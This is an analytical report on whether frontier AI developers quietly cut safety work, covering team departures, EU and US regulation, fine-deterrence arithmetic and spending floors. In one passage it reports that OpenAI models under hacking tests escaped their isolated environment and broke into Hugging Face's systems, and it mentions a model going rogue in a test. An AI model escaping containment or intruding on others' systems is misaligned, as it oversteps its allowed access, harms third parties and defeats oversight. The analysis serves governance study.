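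More recent evidence confirms that OpenAI releases models faster, but not that it tests each one less. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the demands on safety were growing and that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a post on the commentary blog aidatumpoint. In the Future of Life Institute survey, two companies reported that they had at least once given an outside evaluator more than two weeks of continuous access before release. The survey did not cover how much the evaluator got done in that time.

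Team closures are easier to confirm than shorter tests. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and that the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the Mission Alignment team had seven members and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up". OpenAI later merged its safety and research groups under Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in the summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the departures of Achiam, the company's head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams.

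None of this shows how much safety work stopped. Members of a closed team may continue the same research elsewhere in the company, and a departing manager usually has a successor. The merger could help or harm safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests keeping safety staff apart from people whose success depends on releases. But a safety team outside the research group may have little influence over it, and according to an explanation quoted by The Next Web, the merger gives a "more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Staff numbers and work plans from before and after the merger would help show its effect.

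Developers have also changed what they promise to do with test results. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support the option of slowing down or pausing, provided other leading companies stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

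The condition makes commercial sense because a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals and may not make the world much safer. Although the condition does not itself cut safety resources, it could lead to cuts, because a company has less reason to pay for a careful test when a bad result is less likely to change its plans.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the likely harm from its mistakes was growing as its models improved (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during a test. He praised his former colleagues but thought the company was moving too quickly between launches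 to take enough care. He called the company's culture "broken" in an interview with Simon (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

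Robinson's account carries more weight than an anonymous one because he put his name to it and had worked on the safety team. But the published complaint is about the level of care and includes no budget figures. OpenAI could have increased its safety spending every year and still have done too little for the models it was building, which would be hidden underinvestment even without a cut. The improvements listed in OpenAI's reply are compatible with Robinson's criticism unless they were enough to bring its safety work up to the level those models required.

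### Costs that developers have accepted

OpenAI has also taken safety measures that required extra time and computing power. In August 2026 it said it had stopped one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and tested them with simulated attacks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), a new monitoring system for the company's riskiest work added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, it would add about 5% to the total.

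OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring. The pass-through share is therefore zero, and OpenAI would save the full cost if it later weakened the system. Constantin reports that in early October OpenAI also shelved the launch of a model called Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests. This is good evidence that test results can still affect a release at OpenAI, because giving up a launch usually costs far more than running the tests.

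Part of this spending followed a failure that outsiders could see. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Norwegian electricity distributors similarly invested mainly in response to power cuts. But OpenAI also paused because of Astra's strong results in internal tests on 7 August, which meant the company could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Astra had not yet caused any known harm.

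OpenAI also appears to have widened its testing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and its work with various outside testers. Its overall grade, however, fell from C+ to C. OpenAI told the institute that its standard pre-launch tests now include long simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm, which can reveal problems that a single answer would not.

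### When the same work costs less

A developer may spend less on safety because the work has become cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an automated check that cost $1.3 million one year would cost $100,000 the next.

Some kinds of safety work would get cheaper faster than others. The savings are likely to be largest on routine jobs that an older, cheaper model can do well enough, such as marking test answers. But evaluators also have to run the newest model, which may be expensive, and the cost of skilled staff does not fall with the cost of computing.

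Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on evaluations, $6 million of it on computing and $4 million on staff. If all the computing became ten times cheaper, the same work would cost $4.6 million. If half the computing was used to run the newest models and did not get cheaper, it would cost $7.3 million. A developer that cut its budget to $6 million would have money to spare in the first case and be $1.3 million short in the second. Outsiders who saw only that the budget fell from $10 million to $6 million could not tell which had happened.

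AI may also take over some of the research. In the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI listed automating alignment research as one of its areas of work. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development computing in one week of July 2026, the same week as the 6% figure for safety. The 12% figure does not show how much of the AI-driven work concerned safety. If AI systems did safety research well, a company might need fewer people to do research of the same quality.

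Automated safety research is easiest to check when it deals with failures that people have already identified and can measure. Success on these failures would not show that an AI system could find an unknown danger or judge whether a frontier model was safe to release. If automation makes measurable work cheap, a developer could publish more test results while cutting the open-ended research its staff do.

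When safety work gets cheaper, a developer may also have reason to do more of it, as in the earlier worked example. If it puts all the savings into products, it could be doing as much safety work as before but too little for its newer models.

### Telling a saving from a cut

To tell whether a lower budget reflects greater efficiency or a hidden cut in safety work, an outsider would need to know what work the money bought and how well that work found problems. The table below shows two imaginary developers that each reduced their evaluation budgets from $10 million to $6 million. Each developer tries its old and new methods on the same model, which has 20 known flaws.

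| Measure | Both developers, before | Developer A, after | Developer B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $10m | $6m | $6m |
| Planned tests completed | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Known flaws found | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Developer A has probably become more efficient, while Developer B has cut useful work. The number of tests alone would not be enough to tell these cases apart, since a developer could complete all 200 by shortening each one, or drop 80 that duplicated others and still find 18 flaws. Records of staff hours, computing use and postponed work would help explain a change in results. The number of known flaws found is weak evidence about unknown ones, so outsiders would also need to know how much time skilled people spent looking for behaviour that nobody had predicted.

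Outsiders would also need to know the developer's reasons for leaving work out. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not tested how harmful GPT-5.5 could become by training it to excel at dangerous tasks. It had run such tests for biology and hacking on an earlier model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.5 did not need this test because the company keeps its weights private, and it instead tested a version without the usual refusals. This reason is plausible, but it depends on nobody stealing the weights, so outsiders would have to know how well OpenAI protects them to judge whether skipping the test was sensible.

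## What AI laws and pledges require, and who keeps the savings

A developer may have a good reason for skipping a safety test, but the law determines whether it must give that reason to anyone. By December 2026, frontier developers faced an EU law with a detailed code of practice, a California law, similar laws in other states and a voluntary accord with the White House. Members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals.

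These regimes differ in what they set in advance, what outsiders can measure and what consequences a developer faces for a shortfall, but hardly in who keeps the savings. No regime in force repays a developer for safety work, so the pass-through share b is zero and the developer keeps every dollar it cuts from that work unless someone finds out.

| Regime | Status | What it fixes | What outsiders can measure | What a shortfall can cost |
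|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Adequate resources, evaluations and security | Model Reports and incident reports, mostly seen by officials | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A duty to follow the developer's own plan | The published plan and reported incidents | Up to $1m per violation |
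| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The same duty, with a more detailed plan | The published plan and reported incidents | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for later violations |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Four layers of control | Whether teams, auditors and board committees exist | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluation results | A blocked model |
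| MONITOR Act | Bill introduced on 3 December 2026 | Approval before release | Evaluation results | No release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | A blocked model; liability for harm |

### Europe's rules on staff, time and computing power

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model it offers in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company employees. Meta has not signed, so it must show another way that it complies and may receive more requests for information.

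The Code comes closer than any other regime in force to regulating safety resources directly. It directs signatories to provide appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage risk. Evaluation teams should also have adequate access to the model, including versions with few safeguards where security allows, and the Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. That is demanding by recent standards, since few companies told the Future of Life Institute that they had given outside evaluators more than two weeks.

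The 20 days are the only number in these provisions, and a developer can comply with it while reducing the total amount of testing. Ten testers with 20 days each provide 200 days of work. If the developer assigns only five, it still meets the recommendation but gets 100 days. The AI Office could object that five testers are too few, but it would have to show why ten were necessary.

Signatories must normally also have independent outside evaluators test each new model, with the same adequate time and resources. They are exempt if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This exemption avoids pointless repetition, but it gives developers a financial reason to describe a new model as similar to the last.

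Other parts of the Code could make quiet cuts harder to hide. Signatories agree to keep risk management staff independent and to give them incentives to estimate risk correctly, broadly in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Signatories must also keep incident documentation for at least five years, so investigators can still reconstruct what happened years later. Reports of serious incidents must analyse the root cause, which might be a missing test or an unfilled position. But these reports come only after a failure, and most cuts would not lead to one for years, if ever.

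The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Plans that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety plan but lets them decide most of what it contains. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its model weights. If the company doesn't follow its plan, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

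When a law requires AI developers to follow their own safety plans, the legality of a spending cut can depend on the plan's wording. A developer whose plan promises two outside security reviews a year breaks the law if it pays for only one. If the plan promises only "regular" reviews, the same cut may be lawful.

A developer may also change its plan, but SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A company that drops the second review must therefore disclose the cut. For work that the plan describes precisely, this improves on a voluntary policy that a company could ignore without telling anyone.

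California's officials also receive information that the public does not. Large developers must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers don't have to state in any of these documents how much they spent on safety.

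New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach, but it requires a more detailed plan than California's and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but amendments agreed with the governor reduced them to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety plans.

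### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems.
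- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all the others.

The accord gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance.

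All of these are easy to check, and a company could meet most of them without doing much more safety work. It could call three existing employees a safety team and sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, with no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. The minimum standards due in January could matter more, but they are internal, so each company can decide how demanding to make them.

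The board committee is the most promising measure against hidden cuts to safety work. Managers who cut a test to meet a launch date may hide this from directors as well as the public. Having the safety team and the auditor report directly to the committee would make that harder. However, directors also answer to shareholders, who gain from the savings.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". A company that broke the agreement would risk embarrassment and the administration's anger. Both could hurt the company, but the amount of harm isn't fixed in advance.

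### Three proposals in Congress

None of the three federal proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan House bill with transparency rules, independent audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in force. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally joined the new bill.

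Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, is still a discussion draft. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed through House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

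All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ in who does the testing and what the developer must prove. FRONTIER, which is the least prescriptive of the three, relies on independent verification organisations, as does MONITOR. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

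SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. That could reveal cuts that would not appear in a public report, because evaluators who work beside a safety team would notice if half its members left. But if the government tests every model anyway, a developer may decide it can do less testing of its own.

SAFE would also let the regulator require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. A limit on capability growth would reduce the rewards for work that competes with safety, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model recommends, because product teams would gain less from computing power taken from a safety team. The sponsors do not appear to have proposed the limit for that reason, and it would do serious harm if regulators set it badly.

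SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Developers would keep whatever they saved in the meantime.

### How large a fine would have to be

A simple condition shows whether a fine is large enough to discourage a cut. Let S be what the developer saves by cutting safety work, F the fine, and p the probability that a regulator discovers the cut and imposes the fine. If the developer cares only about money, its expected gain from the cut is

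S − pF

The cut does not pay if this is zero or less, which requires

pF ≥ S, or F ≥ S/p

If a developer could save $50 million and faces a 30% chance of a fine, the fine must be at least $50 million/0.3, or about $167 million, to deter it. The threshold is the same if the developer saves $50 million every year and has a 30% chance of discovery each year, because on average it would keep the saving for 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, and collect about $167 million before paying the fine. The fine would have to be even larger to deter a developer that discounts future costs.

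The next table applies the condition to the maximum fine in each law. The EU rows show two imaginary developers, with all amounts in dollars.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at p = 0.3 | Share of the $50m saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1m | $0.3m | 0.6% |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | $0.3m | 0.6% |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3m | $0.9m | 1.8% |
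| EU AI Act, developer with $1bn in revenue | $30m | $9m | 18% |
| EU AI Act, developer with $20bn in revenue | $600m | $180m | 360% |

The state fines are far too small to deter a cut of this size. Even if California discovered every cut, a $1 million fine would take back only a fiftieth of the saving. At p = 0.3, the state would have to prove 167 separate violations to reach the threshold. New York's original ceiling of $30 million for later violations would also have been too low, because the expected fine at the same p would have been $9 million.

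The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue reaches the $167 million needed to deter the cut for any developer with revenue above about $5.6 billion. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be enough even if the Commission had only about an 8% chance of discovering the cut. But the actual fine could be lower, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate to the offence and might not treat a thinly staffed evaluation as one of the worst. At a tenth of the maximum, the fine would be $60 million and its expected cost $18 million, so the cut would again be profitable.

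Regulators could also combine a fine with an order to give up the saving. The developer would then lose F + S if it were caught, so the fine would only need to be S(1 − p)/p, or about $117 million. Such an order resembles the one-way accounts that return a utility's unspent maintenance money to customers, but the regulator would need to know how much the developer had saved.

### What a developer can lose besides the fine

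The condition above leaves out any other loss that discovery would cause. If L stands for those losses, the cut does not pay when

p(F + L) ≥ S

With California's $1 million fine and the same figures as before, L would have to be about $166 million. A loss that large is quite possible for a large developer. One with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose $200 million if a scandal drove away customers who provided 1% of that revenue. The threat is weaker for a company whose customers care mainly about price, or whose rivals have similar scandals.

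A delayed or blocked release could cost a developer more than any state fine. A product that would earn $20 million a month, as in the earlier example of a month-long evaluation, would lose $166 million if delayed a little over eight months. A product that would earn $200 million a month would lose that much in 25 days. The power to block a model therefore puts the most pressure on the developers with the most valuable models, for whom state fines matter least.

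Approval before release also changes who has to act first. Under SB 53, officials must find and prove a violation, whereas under MONITOR the developer could not release the model until it had approval. The probability of discovery may then be high for anything the evaluators test, but it remains low for work they do not examine. A developer could pass every test before release while cutting later monitoring, security or research on future systems. A release decision works best on quality that someone can measure, as do the penalties that seem to have protected the reliability of American electricity supplies.

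Blocking can penalize careful developers if it relies on their own findings. For example, a careful developer might have an 80% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in its model, while a careless one has a 40% chance of finding the same flaw in its own. If reporting the flaw leads to a delay that costs $100 million, the careful developer expects to lose $80 million and the careless one only $40 million. The careless developer might pay more later if the flaw caused harm, but that loss would be uncertain and distant. Testing by independent outsiders reduces this problem because the chance of finding the flaw no longer depends only on the developer's effort.

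Employees can raise the probability of discovery more cheaply than inspectors can. SB 53 protects California-based staff who work on risk if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. Other California-based employees have legal protection if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. In the EU, staff with contracts under European law have had enforceable protection for such reports since August 2026.

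A cut is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 20 employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 46%. But colleagues influence one another, so a culture of silence could keep the figure much lower. A developer could also divide the work so that few people see the whole cut.

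These protections work less well for cuts that break no rule. An employee who sees a team shrink from ten testers to five may not be able to point to a broken promise or a specific danger. Whether the employee has a violation to report depends on how precisely the developer wrote its plan.

### Precise promises and vague ones

The probability p is the chance that someone discovers the cut multiplied by the chance that officials can prove it broke the law. If these chances are 50% and 60%, p is 30%. A vague plan doesn't change the chance of discovery, but it reduces the chance of proof. If the chance of proof falls to 10%, p drops to 5%, and the fine needed to deter a $50 million cut rises from $167 million to $1 billion.

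A duty to follow a self-written plan therefore rewards vague language. A developer that promises 200 tests, 20 days and ten testers can break the law by missing any of those numbers. A rival that promises only "appropriate testing" can do the same work with almost no legal risk, and can later cut that work without changing its plan.

California's fines are probably too small to influence many drafting decisions by themselves. The embarrassment of an official finding may matter more, and could be reason enough for a lawyer to advise vague wording. The larger EU fines might have encouraged vague wording more, but the AI Office can ask whether a developer's resources were adequate, whatever the developer's plan says. Developers therefore gain less from vague drafting, but officials have the harder job of deciding what was adequate.

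There is still a good case for letting developers write their own plans. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. An official list of tests written in 2024 might now require developers to spend money on questions that every model answers correctly. Developers also know more about their own systems than legislatures do. Because the plans are public, outsiders can compare companies' promises and ask why a particular test is missing.

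Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that much of SB 53 codifies practices that large companies already claim to follow, which makes competition fairer. This modestly protects a developer that keeps an expensive promise from competitors that made the same promise and quietly dropped it, at least if the promises were specific and the law is enforced.

Critics reply that developers should not write their own safety rules. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter calling for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments. This objection is strong against voluntary pledges and weaker against a law like SB 53, which at least makes a broken commitment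 punishable, but it still applies wherever nobody checks whether companies comply.

Companies would still have influence if governments set the standards. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. This is one commentator's reading of a draft, but any developer has an interest in standards it can already meet cheaply.

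Officials could keep self-written plans flexible but make them less vague by letting each developer choose its methods while requiring it to state how many people will do the work, for how long and with how much computing power. New York's requirement for more detailed plans is a step in this direction. The results will depend largely on how strictly states apply their laws. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

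### When a minimum standard lowers safety

Many companies build products on an AI model that another company developed, so a government could set a minimum standard for the developer, the companies that adapt its model, or both. Two economic models give different predictions about what happens when the standard applies only to the companies that adapt the AI model.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a developer first raises a model's safety to x, at a cost of x². A second company then adapts the model and may raise its safety to y, at a cost of (y − x)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals y. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue before either invests. The table below uses these formulas and an equal split of revenue.

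| Minimum standard | Developer's safety level (x) | Final safety level (y) | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the second company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the second company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. When the second company must reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing because it knows the other company will do the work rather than lose the product. Final safety falls slightly, and the developer's profit rises at the second company's expense. A lower standard can reduce safety further. With a standard of 0.38, the same formulas give final safety of 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by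 contributing as before.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect no matter how the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. Standards for both companies can work much better. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Each company would like the other to invest more but cannot rely on the other's promise to do so, and the law makes that promise credible.

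*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find the backfiring effect. In its model, one developer supplies several competing companies, which lose money when the AI causes an accident. A minimum standard for those companies never reduces the developer's safety investment and may increase it. The standard has no effect if it is no higher than the level the companies would choose themselves.

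Much of the disagreement comes from when the fees are negotiated. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it can charge more for a safer AI model. Suppose two travel agencies that use the same chatbot would each have to spend $10 million to meet a new standard, and the developer could spend $6 million to do the work for both. If it does so before the fees are settled and wins half of each agency's saving, it earns an extra $10 million, for a net gain of $4 million. If the fees were already fixed, it would not recover the $6 million, so it would leave the work to the agencies.

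Tsoy also points to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost curves and to the absence of competition between the companies that adapt the model. Real contracts probably fall between the two cases. A developer can raise its prices when it releases a better model, but a customer with a long contract may have fixed its fees in advance. Even in Tsoy's model, the developer may invest less than is best for the industry, because it receives only part of the benefit. A very strict standard could also deter companies from using the AI model or drive the developer out of the market.

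The main state laws and the EU's safety rules already apply to the developers of frontier models, so they avoid the design that backfires in the first model. A related problem could arise under SAFE, though this is an inference. Government evaluators would have the second company's role, and a developer that expected them to catch its mistakes might spend less on finding those mistakes itself.

Both models also assume that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, while in Laufer and colleagues' model, customers pay for each improvement in safety. Neither model allows for developers secretly cutting safety work. If officials can measure only part of an AI model's safety, a stricter standard might increase the pressure to save money on the rest.

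## Spending floors, reimbursement and insurance

Under standards and fines, a developer that cuts safety work may be caught, but one that escapes notice keeps the savings. A spending floor requires a developer to put a minimum amount or share of its spending toward a named purpose, so it cannot simply keep the money. Reimbursement moves part of the cost of safety work to taxpayers. Liability makes a developer pay for more of the harm its neglect causes, and insurance can replace that possible future cost with a yearly premium.

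### A third of the research budget

The best-known proposal for a spending floor is a public appeal by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, and cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. The research it recommended included testing for dangerous capabilities, learning how models work internally and defending society against misuse. It also included work on robustness (reliable behaviour in new situations), which paying customers also want.

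Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in the one week for which EconoTimes reported a figure. A developer starting from that share would have to raise it more than fivefold to reach a third.

The proposal doesn't specify what the developer should give up to meet the floor. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety is then 5/55, or about 9%, of research computing. The developer could reach a third by keeping research at 55% of total computing power and splitting it into 18.3% for safety and 36.7% for capabilities. It could also keep capability research at 50% and move 20 percentage points from customers to safety, which would raise safety to 25% of the total and research to 75%. Both options meet the floor,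 but only the first slows the development of more capable models.

In Gan's model, slowing capability research gives safety research more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Under Gan's main assumptions, and if customers may lose only a little service, taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customer service once capability research uses more than about 64% of the total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%, but Gan takes the figure as a reason to slow capability research.

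### How a floor raised medical costs

American health insurers have had a spending floor since 2011. They must spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims for individuals and small groups, and 85% for large groups. An insurer that spends less must refund the shortfall to its customers, so one that collects $100 from individuals and pays $79 in claims owes them $1.

The purpose was to lower premiums, but the rule also weakened the incentive to control costs. Let P be premiums and C claims. An insurer below the 80% floor pays a rebate of 0.8P − C, so the amount left for its administration and profit is

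P − C − (0.8P − C) = 0.2P

An insurer that spends less than the floor on claims must rebate the difference, so lower claims don't raise its profit. The pass-through share b is therefore 1, as in cost-of-service regulation. Suppose the floor is $80 and the insurer could pay a negotiator $1 to reduce hospital bills from $79 to $76. Its rebate would rise from $1 to $4, offsetting the $3 saving, and the negotiator's fee would leave it $1 worse off.

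Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, tested the effect with data from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers that had usually fallen below the spending floor with insurers that already met it. Among the 184 insurers in the individual market, those below the floor raised their ratio of claims to premiums by about 7 percentage points, close to their average shortfall of 8 points. They did so mainly by paying about 7% more in claims per customer, and premiums showed no clear change. In the group market, claims rose by about 2%, but that estimate is imprecise.

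Other parts of the same health reform took effect at about the same time, including cover for customers' children up to the age of 26. These applied to both groups of insurers, so comparing the groups should remove most of their influence. Cicala and colleagues also checked whether sicker customers could explain the result. Even if the low-spending insurers had gained 20% more customers, the newcomers would have had to be 42% sicker than existing customers to explain it. Zhao's paper on the same rule lists several other studies that link it to higher medical costs.

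The rise in claims did not necessarily hurt customers, because insurers may have covered more care rather than paid hospitals more for the same care. Marone told the American Economic Association that part of the increase had probably reduced what patients paid out of pocket. The federal agency in charge cited higher ratios and rebates as evidence of success, although neither shows that patients got better value.

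Insurers had little room to relabel. They could count programmes that improved patients' health as claims, but these cost only about 1% of premiums, and administrative costs changed too little to explain the rise. A medical claim also comes with a bill from a doctor or hospital. Developers do most AI safety work in-house, with no such bill, so relabelling would probably be a larger problem for them. If auditors prevented relabelling, a developer below the floor could still respond as the insurers did, by paying more for the same work.

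Enforcement matters too. Before the federal rule, 29 states had some kind of floor, but officials often applied it to insurers' forecasts without checking what the insurers later spent. In 2010, plans that missed the floor provided over 40% of individual coverage in states where it was 75% or more.

### Meeting the floor with work already under way

A developer could meet a one-third floor with no new safety work. In the example below, the developer has a research budget of $3 billion, so it must report $1 billion of safety spending. It spends $180 million (6%) on safety and $900 million on product reliability, such as reducing factual errors and making the model follow instructions. The amounts in the table are invented and in millions of dollars.

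| Item | No floor | Floor, with free relabelling | Floor, with half of reliability work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety work | 180 | 180 | 550 |
| Product reliability | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Capability research | 1,920 | 1,920 | 1,550 |
| Reliability work counted as safety | 0 | 820 | 450 |
| Reported safety spending | 180 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the developer can relabel work freely, it relabels $820 million of reliability work as safety and changes nothing else. If an auditor accepts only half of the reliability work as safety, the developer has to find another $370 million for safety. The auditor's definition of safety work therefore matters more than the size of the spending floor.

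A developer can count reliability work toward a safety spending floor without lying, because making a model more truthful can reduce both customer complaints and the risk of deception. Bengio and colleagues list honesty among their research goals. An auditor who rejected all reliability work would exclude some useful safety research, but accepting all of it would make the floor ineffective.

A developer could also shrink the budget to which the floor applies. If it reclassified $600 million of capability research as product development, its official research budget would fall to $2.4 billion and the floor to $800 million. An auditor could object only if the developer had accounts that assign costs to purposes. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company says it assesses computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

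### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a floor that tries to avoid the problem of definition. Developers would have to use a minimum share of all their computing power, for example 25%, for safety research whose code and results they publish. They could also donate the computing power to outside safety groups. A companion rule would reserve perhaps 70% for customers, leaving 5% for capability research. Safety research would then get 83% (25/30) of research computing, far more than Bengio and colleagues asked for.

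The AI Futures Project expects that regulators could not reliably separate safety from capability research, because most projects contain both and developers know more about them than regulators do. If only published work counted toward a spending floor, auditors would mainly check that the developer had published it. Suppose a reliability method is worth $100 million to a developer that keeps it secret but only $20 million once rivals can copy it. Under an ordinary spending floor, the developer can call the method safety research and keep the $100 million. Under the publication rule, calling it safety research would cost the developer $80 million.

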